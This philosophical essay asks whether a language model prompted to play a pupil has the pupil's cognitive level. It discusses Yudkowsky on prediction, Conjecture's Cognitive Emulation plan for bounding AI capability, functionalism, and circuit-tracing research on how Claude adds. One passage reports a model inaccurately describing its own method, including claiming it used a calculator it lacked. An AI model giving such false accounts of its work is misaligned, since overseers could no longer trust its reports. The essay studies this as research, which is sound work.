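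Human errors are the most relevant case for a simulated character. According to Yudkowsky, training teaches GPTs to predict errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make can play you convincingly, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky adds that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, since their training task is different from being human and harder.

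### Is predicting people harder than being one?

One commenter called the comparison of difficulty a type error. Among other things, a brain predicts what its senses will detect next. Doing this perfectly would require understanding more or less everything a person could ever see, which seems as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. A perfect text predictor has a harder task than a person who predicts well enough to get through the day, but only because we hold it to a higher standard. If we compare people with GPT-4 at the levels they actually reach, it isn't clear whose task is harder.

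Yudkowsky agreed that predicting text is not harder in principle than the tasks humans face, if we imagine perfect performance at both, and said his post hadn't claimed it was. He endorsed the narrower claim that predicting text has room for more ability than humans bring to being human. That claim is enough to answer the people he was arguing with, but it is weaker than the post's phrase "naked mathematical truth" suggests, and the commenter had good reason to read the post as comparing the tasks themselves.

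Another objection is that although a perfect predictor would have the lowest penalty, we can infer little from this about the predictor that training will actually produce. A network has a limited size and a particular design, so it may do better by improving on the many easy texts than by attempting the hardest ones. Some commenters doubted that such networks could ever predict well enough for the argument to matter. One pointed out that when asked to compute a hash, a scrambled code that a fixed procedure derives from a text, GPT produced a string that had the right length and characters but was otherwise nonsense.

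A defender of the post replied that the argument depends only on the slope of the penalty around human ability, not on the perfect predictor. A system that predicts as well as a person would still reduce its penalty by predicting better, so training continues to push in that direction.

The point about the slope shows that the training objective doesn't cap models at human level, though whether a given network exceeds that level depends on the network. By 2024 a reviewer could fairly call the original question academic, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. They also used synthetic data and rewarded models for good answers, so the people who wrote the original text were even less of a limit.

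The same reviewer criticized the post for concluding that GPTs are predictors because they are trained on a prediction task. The training task doesn't establish what the network is. It is also unclear why a harder task should lead to an unhuman way of thinking. If anything does, it is that the task is different. Yudkowsky's expectation that GPTs won't think as we do is reasonable, but somebody has to look inside the network to find out whether it is true.

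### Who is cleverer than you?

The actress in Yudkowsky's example is cleverer than the character she plays, who makes exactly the mistakes that you would make. The argument therefore concerns the predictor and does not establish the character's cognitive level. Someone who accepts the behavioural standard could accept the whole argument and still say that the character has your level.

The argument for the mechanistic standard needs the further premise that a performance has the cognitive level of whatever produces it. This premise seems odd when applied to plays, because it would make every fool in Shakespeare as clever as the actor playing him. It makes more sense if we want to know what the performer could do. A locksmith playing a man who can't open a door may still be able to open it himself.

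Even as a claim about the predictor, the argument doesn't apply equally to everything a character writes. Yudkowsky himself says that predicting a particular text takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one. A model is trained to predict particular texts, but when a teacher asks it to act as a fifth-grader, it only has to write what some fifth-grader might plausibly write. So the network may be doing an easier task than the one it was trained on. The argument makes it likely that a good predictor has more ability than its weaker characters show, but we can't infer from it how much of that ability went into a particular answer, or how easily a user could bring out the rest.

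### Good at chess for the same reasons

If we can't trust a capable system to stay in a modest role, we could try to build one with only modest abilities. Conjecture, a London start-up that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in 2022, proposed this in February 2023 under the name Cognitive Emulation. The company wanted to build systems whose abilities engineers could predict and limit, rather than give an artificial general intelligence trustworthy goals. It wanted these systems to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

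The first of the proposal's five elements is a "logical" emulation of human thought processes, which Conjecture wanted instead of a simulation of neurons. In Marr's terms, the algorithm should be humanlike, whatever its physical implementation. The proposal doesn't specify how closely the steps must match, which philosophers call the question of grain.

It then asks engineers to minimise what it calls Magic, meaning computation that works although nobody knows why. Most modern machine learning is Magic. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted engineers to keep track of where it was.

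This is also what the company meant by saying that the abstraction must not leak. By default, nothing unaccounted for should happen in the background, and any exception should be labeled. The company based this rule on the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory unless the programmer marks a section of code as "unsafe". Suppose a component is meant to multiply row by row, as a pupil does. If the rows are only for show and a large network produces the total in some unknown way, the abstraction leaks even when the total is right. A fifth-grader simulated by prompting a large network leaks badly by this rule, because the network can also do university mathematics and nothing in the design prevents it from doing so when the text calls for it.

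With less Magic, engineers should be able to predict, track and bound what a system can do. Conjecture noted that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, long after its release. Developers who don't know what their models can do can't tell when they have moved from a harmless model to a dangerous one. Conjecture hoped that engineers who understood the components would know when a system was about to leave the human range.

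Staying in that range would let us use what we already know about people. Laws and institutions work reasonably well because they assume human abilities, and Conjecture wanted systems that were as safe as humans, and for the same reasons. Its test was that you should be able to replace the people in any scheme with cognitive emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves. Conjecture called a system that fails this test "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

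The last element is that the systems should be roughly as corrigible as people, meaning that others can correct and redirect them. People can apply themselves to almost anything, from designing experiments to finishing a video game in record time. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with humanlike thinking, and thought designers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires.

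Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) is a little more concrete. It describes libraries of modules for particular human-level tasks, with language models used sparingly, a person kept in the loop, and reasoning that users can read and edit. The company expected the main danger to shift from systems that pursue the wrong goals to people who misuse the systems.

The replacement test measures behaviour, which is odd for a proposal about mechanism. It resembles Turing's game, with a whole office or laboratory in place of a typed conversation. Trials could never cover every scheme that involves people, so Conjecture still needed its claim that engineers would understand the parts.

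The test also fits badly with the plan to leave out emotions. Conjecture itself says that our laws assume that emotions, culture and self-preservation limit what people do. Threatening to dismiss an employee works because the employee cares about losing the job. An emulation that thinks like an accountant but wants nothing might do the accounts well, but the usual ways of keeping accountants honest would not work on it.

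### The case against cognitive emulation

Readers in 2023 complained most that Conjecture's proposal gave no method. The company withheld nearly all technical details because, it said, other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. One reader answered that if people knew how to "make non-magical, humanlike systems", there would hardly be an alignment problem left. The proposal describes the properties of a finished system but gives outsiders no system to examine, so nobody could judge from it whether the goal was achievable, though that doesn't make the goal wrong.

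It was also unclear whether such systems could compete. Researchers tried for decades to build AI from parts they understood, but deep learning overtook their approach. Conjecture acknowledged that its route would be slower, and compared it to chess, where Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself. One reader who liked the idea guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years, but that mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous in about five.

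A more basic objection, also from chess, is that the demand for humanlike thinking can conflict with the demand for thinking we understand. One reader, an amateur player, wrote that most of the skill in finding a good move comes from an opaque intuition that players build up over many games and can't explain to each other, and that AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. If human skill does work this way, a system that was good at chess for human reasons would be full of Magic. Conjecture concedes in a footnote that much of human intuition belongs in that category.

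Other critics asked what human-level systems would be for. One argued that a single emulation running at human speed does work you could hire a person to do, while a thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of human work in a year and amount to a completely different AI system. Conjecture could reply that such a workforce fails Conjecture's own test, since replacing ten clerks with it would transform any office. But Conjecture also hoped to use its systems to speed up alignment research vastly, and it is hard to see how they could do that without being fast or numerous.

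The limit might not have been very secure. In an interview about the proposal, Leahy said he expected it to be straightforward to make a cognitive emulation superhumanly intelligent by changing some variables, and that the safety case would then fail. The plan depended on a responsible user who followed the rules. We also don't know where the human range ends. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional notation, in which a digit's place determines its value. They then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains.

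Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called "Cognitive Software" in December 2024. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing, so it will not settle these questions. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. The closure doesn't show that cognitive emulation was impossible, since a small company could have failed at it for many other reasons.

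### Resemblance and understanding

The proposal combines two grounds for confidence in a system's limits, that it computes as people do and that we understand it, but a system can have either property without the other. A supermarket cash register that works in binary doesn't add as people do, but we know that no input will make it write a sonnet because we understand how it works. An uploaded human brain, if anyone could make one, would be as humanlike as a machine can be but almost entirely opaque. Conjecture itself says that we would trust an upload because we trusted the copying process, whereas a cognitive emulation was supposed to be understandable in its own right.

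Resemblance is still useful when we don't understand how a mind computes. Nobody can trace the computation in a ten-year-old's head, so our confidence about children's limits comes from long experience with them. If a machine's thinking followed the same course, at the same speed and with the same capacity to learn, much of that experience would apply to the machine. The strongest argument for the mechanistic standard is that it gives us reason to expect the machine to keep matching a child in situations nobody has tried.

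Requiring humanlike computation is too strict as a general condition for a built-in limit, since the cash register and the ten-year-old's look-up table both have such a limit without computing as a human does. For a prompted pupil, neither understanding nor resemblance assures us that such a limit exists.

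## The functionalist view: the same organisation in a different material

Anyone who wants a machine to compute as a child does has to say how alike the two computations must be. Few people think the machine would need a child's nerve cells. Functionalists ignore the material because they hold that having a mind is a matter of how a system's inner states are organised, and that the same organisation could exist in nerve tissue, silicon or anything else that can support it.

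### States defined by what they do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the view that something is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to. That role consists of its causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour.

A simple illustration is a ticket machine that charges £2 and takes £1 and £2 coins. It has two states, Ready and Halfway. When it is Ready, a £2 coin produces a ticket and leaves it Ready, while a £1 coin produces nothing and makes it Halfway. When it is Halfway, a £1 coin produces a ticket, a £2 coin produces a ticket and £1 change, and either coin makes it Ready again. These rules are all there is to being Halfway, so the state can be a dropped lever in one machine and a 1 in a memory chip in another.

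Hilary Putnam applied this idea to minds in the 1960s, using Turing's abstract computers as the model. He argued against the theory that pain is a particular brain state, because it implies that an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could get into that same physical state. Putnam thought it far more plausible that pain in an octopus is whatever state plays the role of pain there. The thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental state or capacity is called multiple realizability. Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences in 1974. For example, economists can state general truths about money even though coins, banknotes and cheques have nothing interesting in common physically.

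Functionalism differs from behaviourism in treating mental states as causes of behaviour, as Open Education Alberta's textbook chapter *Functionalism* explains. Suppose two pupils leave the same question blank, one because a word in it was too hard and the other out of fear of being wrong. A behaviourist has to find the difference in what the two would do on other occasions, whereas a functionalist can say that the pupils are in different states now, and that this is why they would act differently then.

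A system that simulates a pupil must therefore match both a child's answers and the organisation of the inner states behind them. Questions must cause the system's inner states, and those states must affect one another and lead to answers, in the same pattern as in a child.

### A different material or a different procedure

Minds needn't be made of neurons if the same mental state can occur in different materials, as multiple realizability holds. This alone doesn't show that a language model can get its answers by a different procedure from ours and still have the same mental states. That depends on which functional role defines each state.

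Putnam's early functionalism is quite strict about procedure. It identifies a mental state with a state in a machine table, which lists the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. A second ticket machine might have two Ready states and alternate between them after each sale. It sells tickets exactly as the first does, but its table is different, so a strict reader of Putnam would have to say that the two machines are never in the same state. Most of us would prefer to ignore the extra state, but then we need a reason for ignoring some inner differences and not others.

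*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) asks whether language agents have beliefs. These agents combine a language model with a store of sentences recording what they have observed and planned. The stored sentences have meanings and directly affect what the agent does, which satisfies Fodor's conditions for beliefs fairly easily. But functionalism doesn't settle the question until someone specifies the role a state must play to count as a belief. If the role consists only of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, language agents can have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists take the role from scientific psychology, including its account of how human thinking works, and they may deny that language agents have beliefs because the agents work so differently inside. Two functionalists can therefore agree that material is irrelevant and still disagree about whether the same machine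 has beliefs.

### When a system realizes an organisation

A functionalist also needs a rule for deciding whether a physical system has a given organisation. By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism and was arguing that every ordinary object has every organisation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and answers it.

An abstract machine switches back and forth between two states, A and B. We can describe a rock as doing the same between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can call its state s₁ during the first minute, s₂ during the second, and so on up to s₇. If we count the rock as being in A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in B otherwise, it goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method works for any machine without inputs, so if running the right program were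 enough for having a mind, the rock would have one.

Chalmers replies that the rock reproduces only a trace, the states that the machine passes through on one run. A system that realizes the machine must have all the machine's transitions, including those that don't occur on that run. If the table contains a step from C to D, the system must be one that would go to D if it were in C. The steps must also be reliable, and the rock's aren't, because a knock at 12:03 could have sent it into a different state.

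With inputs and outputs added, the condition can be written as two equations. Let f match each physical state p of the system with a state f(p) of the organisation, leaving no state of the organisation without a match. Then for every p and every input i,

f(next(p, i)) = δ(f(p), i)

out(p, i) = λ(f(p), i)

Here next(p, i) is the physical state that the system enters when it receives i in state p, and out(p, i) is the system's output. The organisation's rules are δ for the next state and λ for the output. The first equation means that we get the same result whether we let the system take a step and then find the matching state, or find the matching state first and then let the organisation take the step.

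The condition covers every input, including the ones that nobody ever supplies. The answer sheet from a reading test is only a trace.

Even so, the condition is weaker than it looks. Chalmers shows that for machines without inputs, any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can satisfy the condition. Inputs don't solve the problem if the system keeps a full record of the conversation. Block's look-up table is an example. If we assume for simplicity that Aunt Bertha would always give the same reply to the same series of remarks, we can match each conversation in the table with the state she would be in after it. When the user adds a remark, the longer conversation matches her new state, and the table's reply matches hers. For the hour it covers, the table satisfies both equations although it only looks up its replies.

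This happens because f treats each state as an undivided whole. A person is in many mental states at once. Aunt Bertha remembers the question, wants a cup of tea and suspects that the interviewer is a fool. Block and Fodor objected in 1972 that Putnam's machines leave this out because they are in only one state at a time. Chalmers therefore uses combinatorial-state automata, whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the organisation requires. Shagrir reports in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Chalmers holds that Putnam's proof works for relatively simple machines but not for combinatorial-state automata, which are the more likely model of a mind. The table doesn't meet Chalmers's requirements because it has only its record of the conversation, with no separate part that plays the role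 of Bertha's suspicion.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to what a machine would have done in other circumstances. Bishop was concerned with consciousness, and it does seem strange that a step a machine never takes could affect what it feels now. The appeal is much less strange for cognitive level, because calling someone a weak reader already implies something about how they would handle texts they haven't seen.

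### How finely to compare

The equations don't specify which organisation to look for, or in how much detail. This problem of grain also affects the argument for multiple realizability. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers tend to change grain partway through that argument. They describe psychology coarsely, so that a hungry octopus and a hungry person are both just hungry, but describe brains finely, so that the two brains differ. If we describe the psychology finely too, the octopus and the person also differ in their hunger, since they seek different food in different ways. If we describe brains coarsely, they have enough in common for neuroscientists to identify corresponding areas in people and monkeys.

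In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro ask which differences between two things make them different ways of doing the same job. A corkscrew with two wings that the user pushes down and one with a single folding lever arguably pull a cork in different ways, because they differ in the parts that get the cork out. A difference in colour, as between a red corkscrew and a blue one, doesn't count because it has no effect on how the cork is pulled. Polger and Shapiro also require the difference to be more than the ordinary variation among things of the same kind.

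Both mistakes are easy to make with a simulated pupil. If we describe the organisation as "takes in a text and a question, and gives the right answer 69% of the time", any system with that score has it, and functionalism becomes the same as the behavioural standard. But no two ten-year-olds have the same organisation if we describe it neuron by neuron, or even strategy by strategy. One child sounds out an unfamiliar word, another guesses it from the picture, and the first may also guess when tired.

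So the grain must be coarse enough that the members of the reference group match one another, but fine enough to capture any difference that would change the answer to our question about the system.

### A memory for four digits

Suppose pupil A can hold four digits in memory and loses the oldest when a fifth arrives. System B stores every digit but has a rule that lets it report only the last four. If an examiner reads out 7 2 9 4 6 1, both answer 9 4 6 1. They will give the same answer for any list of any length, so the examiner cannot tell them apart by testing them on more lists.

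If the only inputs are digits and requests to repeat them, the two equations don't distinguish A from B either. We can match each list in B's store with its last four digits. When B hears another digit, the last four digits of its new list are what A would hold. B therefore satisfies the condition for having A's organisation, although it can be in many more states. For lists of up to six digits, A's memory has 11,111 possible contents and B's has 1,111,111.

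An experimenter who could change what is stored inside them would have more to go on.

| What the experimenter does after reading out 7 2 9 4 6 1 | Pupil A reports | System B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 4 6 1 | 9 4 6 1 |
| Changes the stored 9 to a 5 | 5 4 6 1 | 5 4 6 1 |
| Erases the stored 9 | 4 6 1 | 2 4 6 1 |
| Removes the rule about reporting | 9 4 6 1 (there is no rule to remove) | 7 2 9 4 6 1 |

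Changing the 9 shows no difference between A and B, because both use that digit in the same way, but erasing it reveals a difference, because B's rule then finds the next most recent digit, a 2 that A has lost. This experiment could reveal B's larger memory to someone who didn't know that B followed a rule. It would fail if the rule picked out the last four places in the store instead of the last four digits. B would then answer 4 6 1, as A does, and the experimenter would need a different test.

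The difference can also be measured without changing anything. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If the examiner picks each digit at random, the uncertainty about the first digit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. After six digits, A's memory carries 0 bits of information about the first digit, and B's carries all 3.3.

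Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to be a representation. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, using it must enable behaviour that stays reliable when circumstances vary a little, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. Carrying information is not enough by itself. B's stored 7 carries information, but while the rule is in force it makes no difference to anything B reports. Finding the 7 with a probe would show that B had the digit, but not that B was using it.

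A and B are the same if we compare their reports, or if we compare their whole states by the last four digits. They differ if we count the separate places in memory and ask what each contributes. This level of detail isn't too fine for people. Two children who can each hold four digits, one by whispering them and the other by picturing them, still match at this level because neither has kept the 7. It is also fine enough to show whether a pupil could report a fifth digit, so it is a sensible level for this question.

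Ordinary users can discover B's larger memory capacity of 7 in conversation only if something they type makes B drop the rule, such as an offer of a reward or an announcement that the game is over. B's limit is output-only either way, but it is much more secure when users can't lift it.

A language model playing a pupil with a four-digit memory is more like B than A. The list stays in the network's input, and the network can use any part of that input to compute the next token. A designer could make it more like A by having a program delete the older digits before they reach the network.

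### Weak and strong equivalence

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced terms for these degrees of similarity. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, as A and B do with lists of digits. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, or set of basic operations. A calculator that adds two digits in a single step and a child who counts up on their fingers have different architectures, even if both work from right to left and carry.

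In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) find weak equivalence too lenient and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence too demanding. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, and they see no reason why it should. They call Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a grade of their own. Calling their grade "intermediate" is less confusing.

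Two systems match at this intermediate grade to the extent that both make and revise attempts at a problem, return to it over time, tolerate not knowing the answer, respond to the material they are working with, judge which problems are worth pursuing, are accountable to others, and are changed by the work. Richardson and colleagues see these seven features as aspects of a single cycle of trying something, meeting resistance and revising. They would score people and machines on the same tasks, for instance by giving them a problem that lacks the information needed to solve it and recording whether they notice.

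They also distinguish carrying out a feature from only displaying it. This distinction is useful for simulated pupils because a model can write "no, that's wrong, I'll start again" as a child would, without anything in the computation having gone wrong or started again. But when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, the written steps are part of how the model solves it.

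On this basis they rate Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. But the intermediate grade is of little use for judging cognitive level. A ten-year-old and a professional mathematician both make attempts and revise them. Richardson and colleagues even find this cycle in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and in slime moulds building networks, so a match on these features can't establish a level. It wouldn't distinguish A from B either, since they differ in how much they store, not in how they approach a problem. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence would distinguish them, but it would also distinguish the whispering child from the one who pictures the digits. The useful comparison for judging level is between the parts that set the limit.

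### Playing a role and realizing it

So far A and B have each been a single system, but a simulated pupil involves both a predictor and a character. It isn't obvious which of them has the states we should compare with a child's.

Shanahan and colleagues attribute thoughts and knowledge to the character, which lets them avoid attributing human traits to the model. A human actor who plays a fool still has their own beliefs, but this account has no such actor behind the character, since it describes the model's behaviour as "role play all the way down". Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, take this to mean that the network has no mental states. They note that Shanahan's later work is less sweeping, and they read his *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) as open to describing some systems built on language models as having beliefs and aims.

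Chalmers thinks a model can do more than play a role. In a Twitter debate quoted in the online essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Realizing a character means having its mental states, not only acting as if one had them.

The theory behind this remark is in Chalmers (2025), *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which defines a quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has beliefs in any deeper sense. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

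In Berger and Dung's account of Chalmers, role-play and realization of such states differ in how persistent the character is. If the model never drops a character and always does what someone with that character's beliefs and desires would do, it realizes the character. Describing it as an actor would no longer help anyone predict what it does. How much persistence is enough remains an open question.

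A pupil that a designer creates with a prompt is clearly just a role by this criterion, since one sentence from the user can end it. Congdon doubts that even the Assistant persists enough to be more than a role. Most of the model's quasi-beliefs change at once when a user tells it to play a villain, and hardly any psychology is left to describe when a user tells it to act as a Python interpreter. Congdon would rather talk about what the model predicts than what it believes.

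Jack Lindsey of Anthropic raised a different difficulty in the same debate. A model can also continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy is asked when he was born, yet it sounds odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. Lindsey's example raises the question of what makes the Assistant different. The essay answers that the Assistant's role fits the world, since it has real users, files and programs to deal with. A simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife, and he knows programming languages that the real Kennedy could not have known. The essay suggests that it would be difficult to train a model on a great deal of coding and end up with a system that believed it was a president living in the 1960s.

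The simulated pupil is in Kennedy's position. It has no school or parents, and the network that generates it contains far more knowledge than any ten-year-old has. If the essay is right, training the network on useful adult work would make it harder for a designer to keep the pupil's character stable.

The persistence criterion leaves out how behaviour is produced, as System B shows. If nothing a user types can turn off B's rule, B always behaves as something with a four-digit memory would. By the persistence criterion it therefore realizes such a memory, even though the 7 is in its store the whole time. Chalmers could accept this for quasi-states, which depend only on behaviour, but a functionalist who compares the parts can't. Berger and Dung treat a character's persistence as evidence that the model has the character's mental states, but they also allow that the processing could differ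 even if all the behaviour were the same.

### What would have to realize the pupil's states

A functionalist who wants to know whether the pupil's states exist has to find the parts that could play their roles. The network's stored weights can't play them alone, because they are only numbers until a computer runs them. No single computer is a good candidate either, because different data centres may handle successive replies in one conversation, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch observes. He concludes that the lasting companion users seem to meet is an illusion. Chalmers proposes the thread, the series of computations that produce the replies, in which each computation receives the conversation so far from the one before.

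Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply to Birch that looking for the character inside the model is a mistake. They apply Dennett's test of successful prediction to the character itself. On their view, the character emerges between the user and the model and is recorded in the conversation, so it can survive a change of computer.

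They compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a subservient bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps to predict the game. But she has no mind of her own, because an explanation that mentions only the two players is simpler and more robust. Keeling and Street don't think this applies to characters in conversations with language models. For a simulated pupil, though, it is natural to conclude that the character has no mind of its own, since we can predict what happens when the user ends the exercise only if we assume there is a capable player behind the child.

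Birch's point narrows the search for the pupil's lasting states. If only the text of the conversation passes from one reply to the next, any such state must either be written in that text or be recomputed from it for each reply. A recomputed belief could still play the role of a belief, provided the network recomputes it reliably and it has the right effects on the pupil's other states and answers.

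*Fictionalism about Personas* argues against expecting to find such states. It holds that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, and that realists, who think the model has the persona's mental states, can't explain how training would produce those states. This may be right about a whole personality, but training could plausibly produce a single faulty procedure, because running the procedure can be an efficient way to predict its result.

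Yetman recommends tests in which researchers alter a state and check whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. For example, the boy who forgets to shift the second row adds 2,776 and 694 to get 3,470. Researchers might find states in a network that seem to stand for his two rows, and change the second from 694 to 700. If the network is running the boy's procedure, its answer should rise to 3,476. If it first computes the correct answer, 9,716, and then selects a mistake that such a boy might make, interfering with its representation of 9,716 should disturb the answer.

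Cruder interventions can mislead. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) recounts a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor with roughly 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely. Removing certain transistors stopped the game Donkey Kong but not another game. Those transistors did general work that the other game happened not to need, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were dedicated to Donkey Kong. Similarly, disabling part of a network may stop the boy's mistake even if that part isn't where the mistake is made.

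A state that represents the boy's belief also needn't be a belief itself. A teacher who knows that a pupil expects water to boil at 50°C can use this to predict the pupil's answers, but will still wait for 100°C when making tea. Whether a state is a belief depends on what else it affects. Berger and Dung suggest checking whether a model's belief-like states change with the character it is playing, which researchers have begun to do with representations of truth. If they all changed, this would support the view that only the characters have beliefs. If some stayed the same, the model might have beliefs of its own.

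If the tests showed that the network runs the boy's faulty procedure step by step, a functionalist could say that the character is as bad at long multiplication as the boy, and for the same reason. But the match would cover only the part of the network that does the boy's sums. The correct procedure could exist elsewhere in the network, and a prompt about a better pupil could bring it into use, whereas the boy has no correct procedure until someone teaches him one. A functional match would show that the character's limit is built in only if it covered everything in the network that could affect the text. A network that matched the boy that fully would be no better at multiplication than he is, whichever character it was writing.

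## How models reach human-looking answers by other routes

Nobody knows what procedure produces most of what a language model writes. Two-digit addition is one of the few exceptions, because researchers have traced the computation through a working model. It is also a good test of whether a human-level answer implies a human method, because we know the steps that schools teach people to use.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

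*Circuit Tracing* describes a way to follow a computation through a network. Researchers train a replacement that approximates some of the model's parts but is easier to interpret. It consists of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers then draw a graph of which features affect which others on the way to an answer.

In 2025 a team at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model. To find out what an arithmetic feature responded to, the team gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated it.

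When the model completes "36+59=", it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. These numbers are labels for rough ranges, so they needn't match exactly.

The other path finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This second feature works like an entry in an addition table and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

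Suppose, for simplicity, that the model combines the two paths by picking the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. That number is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true sum.

The model doesn't carry a 1. In the school method, the carry adds a ten to the tens column when the units come to more than 9, and a child who forgets it gets 85. The model doesn't need a carry because the path that estimates the size of the sum uses both whole numbers.

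The team also changed features to see whether the answer would change. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicted that year. When the team swapped the feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. So the model had a general way of adding that it could use wherever a text called for a sum, rather than just a stored "36+59=95" as Block's machine would have.

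### The model's account of its method

The team then asked the model how it had got 95. The model's output described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

According to the Anthropic team, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped its arithmetic into whatever predicted the next token well. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

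This is a problem for Turing's comparison with an oral examination. A teacher learns something by asking a child to explain carrying, because a child who can explain it very probably does it. When a model simulating a pupil explains that it carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, it describes a correct method, and a teacher would give it full marks. But the explanation only shows what a pupil would say, and is poor evidence of how the model added the numbers.

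The model's accounts of its own work are sometimes accurate. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did work from the square root of 64, as its written steps stated. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. A reader couldn't have told the true account from the false ones by how convincing they sounded.

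### Whether the route changes the level

The model's two paths and the school method give the same answers on two-digit sums, so the behavioural standard assigns them the same level. The mechanistic standard separates them, though how far depends on how finely it describes the computation. Like the model, many people have memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, and many estimate a total before working it out, but the model combines these steps differently.

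That difference would matter when an answer was wrong. A child who forgets to carry gets an answer that is 10 too low, and only on sums that need a carry. If the model's estimate were off by more than 5, its answer would also be off by 10, but in either direction, and this could happen even on 34 + 51, which needs no carry. An answer of 85 to our original sum fits either method, whereas 105 would count against the forgotten carry. Some mistakes would not help tell the methods apart, since anyone who thinks that 6 + 9 = 14 gets 94 by both.

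The methods should also perform differently on longer numbers. To add 36,412 and 59,273, a child repeats the same small step five times. The network's estimate has to be accurate to only about one part in 20 to fall within 5 of 95, but to about one part in 20,000 to fall within 5 of 95,685. For the longer sum, the network would need a far better estimate, additional paths for the middle digits, or the chance to write out its working. A perfect score on two-digit sums is therefore weaker evidence that the model can add longer numbers than the same score would be for a child. These predictions come from the simplified version of the circuit, and the network may do something else with longer numbers.

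### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Claude's training did not require it to add as people do, but Centaur's developers trained it to match people's choices, including bad ones, so Centaur is a more demanding case. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. For one experiment, the text describes how leafy and branchy a tree is, which key the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and how many points this earned.

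They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and trained added ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice counted in training, so the model learned to predict what people did, not the wording of the instructions.

The developers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured the penalty used to train predictors, −log p, averaged over people's actual choices and using natural logarithms instead of bits. A coin toss between two options would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, while the others gave it 56% or 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all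 but one experiment.

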